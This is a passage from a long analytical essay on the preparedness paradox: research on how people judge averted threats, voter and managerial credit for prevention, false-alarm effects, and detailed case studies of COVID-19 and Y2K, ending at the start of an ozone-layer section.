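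Insurance records seem to show the same cycle. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the number of new policies under the US flood insurance programme rose by 53% in a year. By 2008, new purchases had fallen back to their earlier level, and policyholders had cancelled a third of existing policies. Meyer cautions that these figures are inconclusive, since people may have bought too much insurance out of fear and later corrected the mistake. He therefore used a game, in which he could calculate the right amount of protection.

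In a second game, players could make lasting improvements to their houses, and they ended up much better protected, though only after losses they could have avoided. An improvement such as raising a house on stilts lasts even if the owner loses interest, while people are more likely to forget precautions they must choose again each time.

Near misses often make people less inclined to prepare, although they could in principle remind people of a threat in a way that quiet years do not. Meyer cites experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, published in 2008, in which a close encounter that did no damage made people less willing to pay for protection, apparently because they expected the next threat to miss as well. In Meyer's own game, players who had just watched a storm pass at a distance spent slightly less on protection against the next one, but only when the storm that missed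 them was of the highest category.

A 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, explains why near misses don't always reassure people. People can see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did. If a hurricane turns away twenty miles from a town, residents may remember that the town was spared and feel safe. If the storm also brings a tree down across an empty bed, the owner is more likely to remember that the tree could have hurt someone. The next hurricane poses the same risk to both, but the second memory makes people more cautious.

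People can also hold a near miss against whoever was in charge, at least when they can see how close disaster came. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* describes research by Matejas Mackin and Neal Roese on what psychologists call "counterfactual catastrophes," such as a war that two countries avoid at the last moment. The public may lose trust in a president who ran that risk, even though no war came. Successful prevention often stops a danger long before that point, which leaves people nothing as vivid to imagine.

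Knowing that they have taken precautions may not in itself make people complacent. *Magical thinking in predictions of negative events* (van Wolferen, Inbar and Zeelenberg, 2013) reports three attempts to reproduce an experiment in which reminding people of their precautions made the related risks seem less likely. None found the effect. Uneventful experience seems more likely to make people complacent than the thought of being protected.

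### What voters and managers reward

If people undervalue the losses they avoid themselves, they will probably give politicians little credit for avoiding losses on their behalf. The best-known evidence is Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's 2009 paper, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared federal disaster spending in American counties with those counties' presidential votes. The president's party gained votes where it had spent money on disaster relief, but they detected no gain from preparedness spending, though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage.

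Votes can't show what voters were thinking. A family knows when it has received a relief cheque, but it may never hear that the county has widened a drainage channel. This result is an example of the preparedness paradox only if voters noticed the drainage work and later decided it was unnecessary, but their not knowing about the work would explain the result just as well.

Later research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino suggests that ignorance plays a larger role. Residents of fire-prone parts of Northern California and of hurricane coasts were no more willing to support preparedness spending than people who had seen few disasters, according to *Preparation versus relief* (2021), from Washington University in St. Louis. Bechtel and Mannino had expected people who had lived through disasters to be more willing, and concluded that a lack of information may matter more to this opposition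 than personal experience does. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only need to suffer a disaster to appreciate prevention, and with Meyer's game, in which losses did make people spend more. One difference is that Meyer's players were buying protection for their own houses.

People also sometimes spend too much on prevention. *Preferences for Prevention* reports an experiment with real payments in which participants assumed that expensive disasters must be expensive to prevent, even after the researchers told them otherwise. As a result, they failed to prevent small disasters and paid too much to prevent large ones that had a cheap solution. The results also suggest that someone who warns of a disaster may lose support by dwelling on how terrible it would be, because people come to see it as too big to solve.

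*The Curse of Intangibility*, a work in progress by Cherry and a co-author, proposes a general explanation of why prevention earns so little credit. It calls an outcome intangible if people can't observe it, can't tell it from random variation or can't attribute it to a cause. Successful prevention is usually intangible in at least one of these ways, while failure is visible and someone is blamed for it. The paper's examples include the 2025 Los Angeles fires and falling vaccination rates.

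Even voters who reasoned perfectly might not credit officials when calm follows their precautions. Calm follows wasteful precautions as well as necessary ones, so rewarding officials every time would encourage waste.

Within organisations, the same lack of credit can start a self-reinforcing decline, which Nelson Repenning and John Sterman describe in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). A manager whose plant is falling short of its target can have people work harder or spend time on maintenance, training and better methods. Working harder raises output at once, whereas maintenance takes hours away from production and its benefits come later. So managers under pressure cut maintenance, and output rises for a while.

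Suppose a crew works 40 hours a week, spends 8 of them on maintenance and makes 10 units in each remaining hour, for a total of 320. If it drops the maintenance, it makes 400. But if the neglected machines then lose 2% of their output every week, production will be back to 320 after eleven weeks and still falling. By then the manager has had almost three months of evidence that cutting maintenance works. When output falls, pushing people harder looks like the proven remedy, and there is less time than ever for repairs, a pattern Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

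People who rescue a failing machine at midnight are treated as heroes, but the technician whose machine never failed is not. The trap can arise even when everyone knows that machines break, as long as neglect takes time to cause harm and managers judge by recent results. It explains why organisations underfund prevention, but it doesn't show that they come to see the threats they averted as false alarms.

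### False alarms and later warnings

When people dismiss an averted threat as a false alarm, the greatest harm may come if they ignore the next warning. Research on the "cry wolf" effect, which looks at what happens after actual false alarms, gives a rough idea of how large that harm could be, because people should lose about as much trust in a forecaster if they wrongly remember a false alarm as if there really was one.

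Officials ordered people to leave the Carolina coast twice in the summer of 1996, for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied these evacuations and reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that earlier false alarms played little part in residents' decisions about whether to leave, and that residents judged each storm individually.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reached a different conclusion about tornadoes in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas by the share of warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people. They measured deaths rather than what people tell an interviewer. But areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in unrecorded ways, and the data don't show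 whether the victims had heard the warnings and dismissed them.

More recent surveys cast doubt on whether frequent false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published results from more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. People's beliefs about how often tornado warnings were false did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. The actual rate also didn't predict whether people said they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter. People probably overstate how often they shelter, but if residents don't know the local false-alarm rate, it is hard to see how it could be changing their behaviour.

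A laboratory experiment suggests one reason people tolerate false alarms. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) measured how much people would pay for warnings of varying accuracy about a bad event whose probability they knew. When the event was unlikely, participants did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of additional false alarms, so they tolerated more of them than they should have.

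These findings may not fully apply to averted threats. When a hurricane turns out to sea, it still appears on weather maps, so people who evacuated know the danger was real. Following a tornado warning also takes only perhaps half an hour in a basement. People have more reason to feel cheated when a warning leads to years of expensive precautions and the danger never becomes visible, and the storm studies provide little evidence of how they respond.

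### COVID-19

The pandemic is the largest recent case in which people have argued over whether a response was excessive. *When you do it right it looks like you're overreacting* (2021), a Social Science Research Council article by Kominsky and colleagues, describes their survey of 450 US residents in mid-January 2021, near one of the worst peaks. Respondents who thought the pandemic had caused more illness and death tended to see the health measures as less of an overreaction. This would be expected if people infer the size of a threat from the harm they can see, but it would equally be expected if people who had opposed the measures all along also played down the deaths.

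*Can policy responses to pandemics reduce mass fear*, a larger experiment, gave 5,461 Americans in June 2020 accounts of an outbreak that varied in its initial severity, the government's response, the speed of that response and the outcome. People's fear depended strongly on the outcome, and was lower when the outbreak ended quietly. It depended only mildly on the initial severity, and hardly at all on what the government had done or how quickly. Fear probably affects how much people will give up the next time, though it is not the same as a belief about what would have happened otherwise.

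Opinion remained divided long after the restrictions ended. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, nearly four in ten Americans said there should have been fewer limits on public activity in their area. Most of the others thought the limits had been about right.

Such figures are a poor measure of the preparedness paradox because more than a million Americans died, so people who think the restrictions were too strict can't be basing that view on an absence of disaster. They may instead think the restrictions didn't work or did too much damage of their own.

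Many people give great weight to the harms linked to lockdowns. University of Michigan's *Americans prioritized preventing lockdown harms over COVID-19 deaths* describes a study that made participants choose between preventing COVID deaths and preventing another harm linked to lockdowns. When the other harm was child abuse, 75% chose to prevent it, compared with 66% for domestic violence and 55% for deaths from economic decline. When all three were combined, 90% chose to prevent them over COVID deaths. The choices were artificial, since no government ever faced them in this form, and the percentages would surely change with the number of victims on each side. But participants could give any of these answers without believing that the virus was harmless.

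Places where the measures kept deaths very low offer a better test. New Zealand closed its borders, locked down early and had recorded fewer than 30 deaths by October 2020, when it held a general election. Voters gave the governing Labour Party an outright majority, the first for any party since the country adopted proportional representation in 1996, whereas the paradox implies that they would punish the government for overreacting to so small a toll. New Zealanders could follow the epidemic in Britain and the United States on the news, so they had an unusually clear picture of what they had avoided. Labour lost power three years later, after a long period of rising prices and other troubles, and nobody can say how much voters' views of the lockdowns contributed.

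Contreras and colleagues propose, as a theory, that people's interpretation of a lack of illness depends on solidarity. People who see themselves as having acted together can take it as a shared success, while those in a society split into hostile groups more readily take it as evidence that somebody exaggerated the threat. The theory fits New Zealand in 2020 and the quarrels in the United States, but several other explanations would fit them too.

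### Credit and trust

In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less they credit the prophet afterward, because heeding the warning prevents the harm it predicted. He supports this with examples but did not measure it. His claim is about credit rather than trust, and people may still evacuate a coastline when a meteorologist they never thanked issues another warning.

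The January 2021 survey comes closest to linking these judgements to behaviour. People who thought the COVID measures were an overreaction were much more likely to say they had disobeyed them. This is only a correlation, as the SSRC article acknowledges. People who found the rules unbearable may have broken them first, then called them an overreaction to justify it. The survey also covered a response that was still under way, and it did not measure whether people would believe the same experts again.

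There is good evidence that people undervalue prevention. They did so in Meyer's game even when they could read what they had saved, and voting records and what happens in factories agree with this. There is much less evidence that successful prevention makes people doubt the threat itself, and in the most direct experiments success made them a little less critical. It is plausible that those who gave the warning suffer a lasting loss of trust, but this rests mainly on an analogy with false alarms about storms, where the effect is disputed. None of the studies described here follows the same people from one warning to the next. Researchers would need to do that to show whether people come to see an averted threat as a false alarm, and whether that makes them less willing to listen to the same source later.

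## Y2K: a repaired problem remembered as an exaggeration

Y2K is Kayyem's best example of the preparedness paradox, and one of the few for which pollsters recorded American opinion both immediately afterwards, on January 2, 2000, and a generation later, in January 2024. The two sets of answers look very different. Whether the later answers are mistaken depends on what the computers would have done without repairs, which people who worked on the problem and people who studied it still dispute.

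### The fault and the repairs

In the 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers saved space by recording only the last two digits of a year. The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) gives an example of the resulting problem in *New Initials, Old Issues*. To find the age in 1999 of someone born in 1950, a computer subtracted 50 from 99 and got 49. In 2000, it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50.

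A program that didn't use the age would carry on as before. Others might store −50 as a valid age and pass it to other systems, or stop working. Loeb notes that it was almost impossible to predict how a given system would respond, so each one had to be checked. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" with two-digit years as early as 1971, but few organisations took the problem seriously until the mid-1990s, a few years before a fixed deadline.

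Remediation meant finding and repairing or replacing computer systems that could mishandle dates after 1999. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the US Congress's auditors, set out how federal agencies should do it. An agency first had to list every system it owned and rank them by the consequences of failure. Many of these systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, so the inventory was a large job. The Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had.

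Programmers then repaired, replaced or scrapped the systems on the list and tested the results. In one scheme GAO recommended as an example, they tested each program alone, then several together, then the whole system, and finally the system with live data. Meanwhile, other staff wrote contingency plans for doing the work by hand or coping with bad data from outside.

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. Where there was no room for them, programmers could keep two digits and add a rule for reading them, a method known as windowing. In an example from The Conversation, a program reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. The cut-off has to suit the data. This one would still give the person born in 1950 an age of −50, because the program would read the birth year as 2050.

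Neither method worked for many embedded chips, the small processors built into lifts, pumps and medical devices, because their instructions were part of the hardware. Owners had to replace the faulty ones. These chips caused the greatest alarm because nobody knew at first how many tracked the date or what they would do when it changed.

The federal government started slowly but finished in time. The share of critical systems in its 24 largest departments and agencies that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% by December 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000).

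### What the repairs cost and what failed anyway

Nobody kept central accounts of Y2K spending, so all the totals are estimates. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Gartner, a consultancy, estimated it at $150 billion to $225 billion. For worldwide spending, the committee cites one estimate of $320 billion and another, from a Newsweek journalist, of $500 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, estimated that private organisations alone had spent $200 billion. Some of this money probably bought computers that firms would have bought a few years later anyway.

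Y2K errors caused hundreds of problems in January 2000, nearly all of them minor. The Pentagon could not process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems and relied on backup procedures until January 3. At eight sites, the alarms that warn air traffic controllers of dangerous changes in the wind failed for about two hours. GAO noted that this could have affected flights in severe weather. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Doctors and hospitals submitted at least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099.

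Abroad, a court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999, dialysis machines failed in Egypt, and 8,900 people in Russia's far east lost their heating when a boiler pump broke down. The Senate committee considered its sources for these cases reliable but could not verify each case or establish that the date had caused it. The repairs caused some of the trouble. Manatee County in Florida sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after changes intended to prevent the fault, and a Y2K update introduced so many errors into the government listings in Milwaukee's phone book that the publisher agreed to reprint them.

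Y2K managers from governments and large companies compared their experiences at a conference in late January. They estimated that 80% of the failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly, as Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*. Several managers had expected few major disruptions, but none had expected fewer than actually occurred.

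The Senate committee concluded that the effort had been justified, because the evidence it heard in 1998 and early 1999 made the risks of inaction "too dire to justify a lesser effort." But it found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising." It also reported that the expected failure rate of embedded chips, one of the main fears, had fallen sharply before 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, or 10 in a million.

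The alarm about chips seems to have been mostly false. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that serious risks from them were confined to a few situations, and that a chip "failure" often meant that an operator saw the wrong information on a screen while the electricity or telephone service continued. But the center believed that many financial and business software systems would have stopped completely without repairs.

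### The case for "fix on failure"

The Australian economist John Quiggin called the Y2K effort excessive in newspaper columns before the date changed. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that must run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, and left the rest until something went wrong, a policy known as "fix on failure." He points out that computers broke down all the time in the 1990s and that organisations had long experience of working around the failures.

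Much of his evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the end of that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The country worked only on critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought it was doing too little even on those. A quasi-official British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. But Italy had no serious disruption, and neither did the many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries that had not prepared.

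Quiggin's other main evidence is how few failures were reported in 1999. Accounting programs process future dates, and for many organisations the 2000 financial year began during 1999, so their software had to handle the new dates months early. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

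This is good evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence against a handful of serious failures. If one critical failure was expected in 1999, there was still a 37% chance of seeing none, and about two more would have been expected in 2000. Organisations had also been repairing critical systems for several years, so the calm that Quiggin used to question the policy was partly a result of it. An accounting program may have to handle dates in 2000 in July 1999, but the clock in a pump or an alarm doesn't reach 2000 until midnight on December 31. The quiet financial years therefore showed little about embedded chips, and only the later tests gave good reason to stop worrying about them.

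### Why the late starters escaped

Italy is useful evidence of what would have happened without repairs only if its systems went unrepaired. According to Umpleby, when Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational corporations had apparently been working with them already, and nobody had told the government. These companies did similar work in many countries because their factories needed power and supplies, even if their own computers worked perfectly. Shell, for example, ran technical training and shared information on which systems were vulnerable.

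Many countries also did more at the last minute than outsiders realised, and did it cheaply. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents. The cost of repairing a 300,000-line program therefore fell from at least $300,000 to perhaps $10,000. Late starters could also skip equipment that others had already tested and found harmless.

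Quiggin discusses this "piggyback" argument and finds it inconsistent with the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, shouldn't have done what Italy did. That is a fair question for a country of Australia's size, but not everyone could have followed Italy's example, since somebody had to test the equipment and pay for the early tools before others could borrow the results. The cooperation center adds that those who started early depended most on computers and had the most to lose by waiting.

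Some late starters set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year instead of repairing the software, which kept the machines running with the wrong date. The Senate committee says most fixes outside the United States were of this kind and would need permanent repairs later. Turning back a clock was still a precaution, so the calm that followed doesn't show that the fault was harmless. But it does suggest that a much cheaper precaution could often get a system past January 1, which supports Quiggin's case about the cost.

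Another common explanation is that countries such as Italy had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin calls this absurd because computers were everywhere in Italy, and he adds that on the standard account, countries with the oldest machines should have suffered most. The number of computers also probably can't be the whole explanation, because the cooperation center's index of spending, which adjusted for how many automated systems a country had, still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper late repairs and unrecorded costs may explain much of the gap, but it is hard to believe that Bulgaria did the same work as Sweden for less than a hundredth of the price.

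In the spring of 1999, foreign specialists learned that the monitoring systems of Russian and Ukrainian nuclear reactors could not handle the new dates. According to Umpleby, shutting the reactors down would have created another danger, because a reactor core stays hot for months and needs electricity to keep its cooling water moving. The fossil-fuel plants that might have supplied that electricity also had Y2K faults. American and European organisations helped local engineers repair the essential equipment, and operators ran the fossil-fuel plants by hand. Nobody knows whether an accident would otherwise have followed, but Russia had acted on the warning before its quiet New Year.

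### What happened to systems that nobody repaired

Failures were also more common than they seemed. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Germany, Britain and Canada, had reported no incidents to the cooperation center even though reliable news services had described some in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to the Deseret News. The American figures were incomplete too. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Willemssen (2000) explained that the government could not make private companies report their problems and had designed its reporting system to record disruptions, not every fault.

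Surveys found more problems. About 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures, and the committee lists malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. Even before the date changed, over 70% of American companies surveyed said they had experienced Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of these faults.

But underreporting explains only why people didn't hear about minor failures, such as a batch of misdated invoices. Nobody could have hidden a week without electricity. In its final report, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion gave unreported faults as a reason small businesses seemed to have had so few problems. Quiggin concludes from this that if thousands of firms had faults and corrected them before their customers noticed, fix on failure worked for those firms.

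The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between businesses that installed the repair and those that had the same software but did not. Shops that ignored a free upgrade from the payment company CyberCash charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had not updated its accounting software lost access to its accounts. Most of the misdated Medicare claims came from providers that had not upgraded their systems.

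These cases are hard to reconcile with the view that there was never a problem. They also show that an unrepaired fault usually left a small business with an annoying job for the following week. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened at banks or power companies, because those repaired their systems first. The unrepaired systems were unusually low-risk, like the untreated patients in the medical simulations of Pajouheshnia and colleagues. Some organisations that did nothing may also have benefited from repairs that software companies distributed worldwide.

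Programmers often cite the faults they found in advance. They did so again in the comments on *Y2K*, a blog post in which Quiggin repeated his argument for the 25th anniversary. One engineer recalled finding faults in laboratory software that processed medical tests for millions of patients in Queensland, where some results are urgent and the samples spoil. A simultaneous failure would have left a backlog that the laboratories could not easily clear.

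Quiggin answered that such examples confirmed his point. He wrote that the repairs to critical systems in large organisations were a success, but he objected to applying the same standard to everyone else. He sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and working papers, where the recommended precautions even included checking the microwave ovens. When another commenter raised the risk of miscalculated capital gains taxes, he replied that such calculations go wrong all the time for all kinds of reasons, and that people mostly correct them afterwards.

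### A verdict on each claim

The threat was real, although part of the alarm was false. Two-digit dates did cause failures, programmers found faults in systems that people's health depended on, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair. But the fear that embedded chips would bring industrial society to a halt would have proved wrong even if nobody had replaced any chips.

The response also fairly clearly prevented harm, but nobody has measured how much. Repairing a program that would have lost a patient's test results prevents that loss, but it doesn't follow that repairs prevented a national disaster, because people might have fixed most of the faults before they spread. Bennett's statement that the problems could have been catastrophic without the work of his committee and others goes beyond the evidence in the committee's report.

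The third claim, that the benefits outweighed the costs, is the weakest. Americans produced about $9.6 trillion of goods and services in 1999, so the $100 billion spent on repairs equalled just under four days of national output. The repairs paid for themselves if they prevented as much economic damage as a complete national standstill of that length. Failures in payroll, billing and stock control at thousands of large firms might have cost that much, but most firms would have kept working while they dealt with the faults, as the small ones did.

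Repairing critical systems was probably well worth the money, but a large part of the remaining effort probably was not. Nobody can say how large, because no government seriously compared the costs and benefits. Australia's official account of its A$12 billion effort, for example, was 17 pages long.

Even so, governments could not have saved all of the wasted money by following Quiggin's advice. He thinks the evidence for the cheaper policy was sufficient by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. But GAO had told federal agencies to finish their repairs by mid-1998 to leave time for testing. Organisations that kept roughly to this schedule had already spent much of the money when the reassuring evidence arrived.

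Fix on failure also worked better in January 2000 than it would have without preparation. The date changed on a holiday weekend, and Willemssen says that agencies and firms had people finding and correcting errors before they could affect the public. Umpleby mentions a report that so much equipment was switched off that electricity use fell to a third of its normal level, so when some power equipment failed, other plants could make up the difference. Keeping engineers on duty for a weekend costs far less than rewriting millions of lines of code, and it may have been one of the most cost-effective parts of the effort.

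Quiggin attributes the overspending mainly to how organisations assign blame. A manager who recommended waiting for failures would get little credit if nothing happened, and might face a lawsuit if something did. Repairing everything was safe, because people could always credit the repairs for a quiet outcome. Crediting the repairs is the opposite of the preparedness paradox, and most of the public did so for a short time after the date changed.

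### How opinion changed

Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* describes a survey of 622 American adults on December 28, 1999. In the survey, 59% called the warnings in the news "necessary precautions" and 38% called them "unnecessary overreactions."

Five days later, the date had changed and almost nothing had happened. CBS News' *Poll*, based on telephone interviews with 707 adults on January 2, 2000, lists two explanations for why there were few Y2K problems. 63% of respondents chose "time and effort spent fixing them," and 32% chose "problems not serious to begin with." The share of sceptics was slightly lower than in Gallup's survey, though it should have risen if a quiet outcome immediately made a threat look exaggerated. However, the two polls asked different questions, and each had a margin of error of four points.

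People may have given this answer without thinking much about computers. CBS News also asked why there had been no terrorist attacks over the New Year weekend, and the answers were almost the same: 59% credited the government's precautions, and 32% said the threats had not been serious. In the first days after a warning, many people may assume that precautions worked.

In January 2024, YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults online and asked those aged 30 and over about Y2K. Of these, 68% called it "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources," 14% called it "a serious problem which was effectively managed," and 18% were unsure. Leaving out people who gave neither answer, the sceptical share was about a third in 2000 and more than four fifths in 2024.

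Opinion probably moved a long way, but the two polls can't show how far because their questions differed. CBS News asked why there were so few problems. YouGov asked people to choose between two judgements that each combined several claims. Someone who believed that the fault was real, the repairs worked and half the money was wasted could easily answer the CBS question, but neither of YouGov's descriptions would fit. The word "wasted" might well push such a person towards the sceptical answer.

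Answers to another question in the same YouGov survey suggest how much the wording matters. When asked about the concern people had expressed over Y2K beforehand, with no mention of money, 57% said there had been too much, 25% said the right amount and 4% said too little. The sceptics still led, but by about two to one instead of nearly five to one.

The polls also sampled different people. The youngest respondents in 2024 had been five years old when the date changed, and many of the adults interviewed in 2000 had since died. YouGov drew its sample from volunteers on an internet panel, whereas CBS News telephoned a random sample. Neither organisation re-interviewed its earlier respondents, so nobody knows how many people changed their minds.

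Part of the change may come from how people remember the alarm. In 2024, 72% of respondents remembered most other people being concerned, although only 32% said they had been concerned themselves. Those who remembered a very worried public were especially likely to say there had been too much concern. The failures have also faded from memory. In all, 52% said Y2K had caused no disruption at all, while 29% remembered minor disruption, which is what happened.

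People who call Y2K exaggerated may mean different things. If they mean the predictions that lifts and microwave ovens would fail, they are right, and if they mean that the spending was excessive, they have a good case. They are recasting an averted threat as a false alarm only if they believe that the hospital laboratories, banks and benefit offices would have been fine without repairs, and no pollster has asked them that. Loeb, writing in 2026, regrets the habit of shrugging or laughing at a challenge that was "successfully met," but people can laugh at the bunkers and tinned food without thinking that the programmers wasted their time.

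Y2K's reputation as an exaggeration seems to have done little harm to the people who handled it. In the YouGov survey, more respondents approved than disapproved of how the institutions had dealt with the problem, even though most thought time and resources had been wasted. Computer companies and banks were rated slightly better than Congress, President Clinton and Vice President Gore. Perhaps people forgive precautions that didn't noticeably affect them, or blame the press for the exaggeration.

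The Conversation reports that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite Y2K as evidence that experts are not to be trusted, and people have since used it against warnings about AI. These arguments have not stopped engineers from preparing for the next date fault. Many Unix systems count the seconds since January 1, 1970 in a number that will become too large for its storage space in 2038, and programmers have been replacing the affected software. The Senate committee even expected the publicity around Y2K to make such faults less likely to take anyone by surprise. The people who have to act on the 2038 warning mostly understand the fault, so the public's opinion of Y2K matters little to them.

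### A deadline that passed

Y2K can't show whether a change in opinion would undo a precaution, because the work was finished before opinion changed. GAO called the crisis "finite." Organisations had spent the money by January 2000, and the repaired programs kept working whether or not people still believed in the danger. The Senate committee disbanded on February 29. The White House council stayed open a month longer to watch for problems with the leap-year date, then "packed up its boxes and closed its doors," according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

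If the repairs had needed new funding every year, the 68% who now call Y2K exaggerated could have voted to stop paying for them. An AI pause would need that kind of continuing support, because developers could resume work whenever the pause ended.

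## The ozone layer: a threat measured while it was being averted

Protecting the ozone layer takes much longer than the Y2K repairs did. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that destroy it, and they will have to keep the restrictions in place for decades more because any country could resume production. The ozone layer is therefore a better test than Y2K of whether people keep supporting a precaution as the harm recedes. Scientists also have a much better idea of what would have happened without the restrictions, partly because some of the harm came before they could work.

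### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90% of the atmosphere's ozone lies between roughly 6 and 31 miles up (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, *Expanding the Watch*, 2026). This ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They don't burn and they react with almost nothing, which made them safe in a kitchen. It also means that nothing destroys them before they drift up to the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them there. Strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone in two steps:

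Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves ordinary oxygen and an unchanged chlorine atom, which can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another chemical binds it.

The damage is far worse over Antarctica. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that contains the ozone layer, is normally bound in compounds that don't destroy ozone. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine into forms that sunlight easily breaks apart. When the sun returns in spring, the freed chlorine destroys much of the ozone within weeks.

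Nobody foresaw the Antarctic losses, and official estimates of the danger had been shrinking. In 1979 the US National Research Council estimated that the world would eventually lose about 16% of its ozone, but in 1984 it lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%. A sceptic could have cited the 1984 figure to argue that the alarm had been overdone. Then, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by about a third, which showed that the warning had been too mild.

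### What governments agreed to do

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole. NASA aircraft flying into it from Chile that month measured steep drops in ozone wherever a chlorine compound from the reactions above was plentiful, but the results came out after the signing.

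Halving CFC use would not have been enough, because the gases last so long that chlorine would have kept building up. Governments tightened the treaty in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that don't harm ozone but warm the climate. Every country has ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that runs it, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have gone out of use.

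### The hole in 2025 and 2026

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010.

According to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, the 2026 ozone hole covered an average of 9.6 million square miles in peak season, more than twice the area of the United States. That made it the seventh largest in 48 years of records.

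Chemical levels vary little from one year to the next, but the weather varies more, and in 2026 the polar vortex was unusually strong. Someone judging the treaty by a single year would have called it a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026. A better comparison holds the weather fixed. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, or roughly 10% to 20%, if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 peak.

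Recovery is slow because ozone-depleting gases take decades to break down. Their levels over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stayed as they were.

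Those dates may slip. In Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (2026), Suzanne Paulson, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, says the hole has been healing more slowly than scientists had predicted. One cause of delay is that the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products. Negotiators had assumed that 0.5% of this material would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues put the figure at typically 3.6% and estimate that leaks at that rate could delay recovery outside the tropics and poles by about seven years.

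### Simulating a world without the treaty

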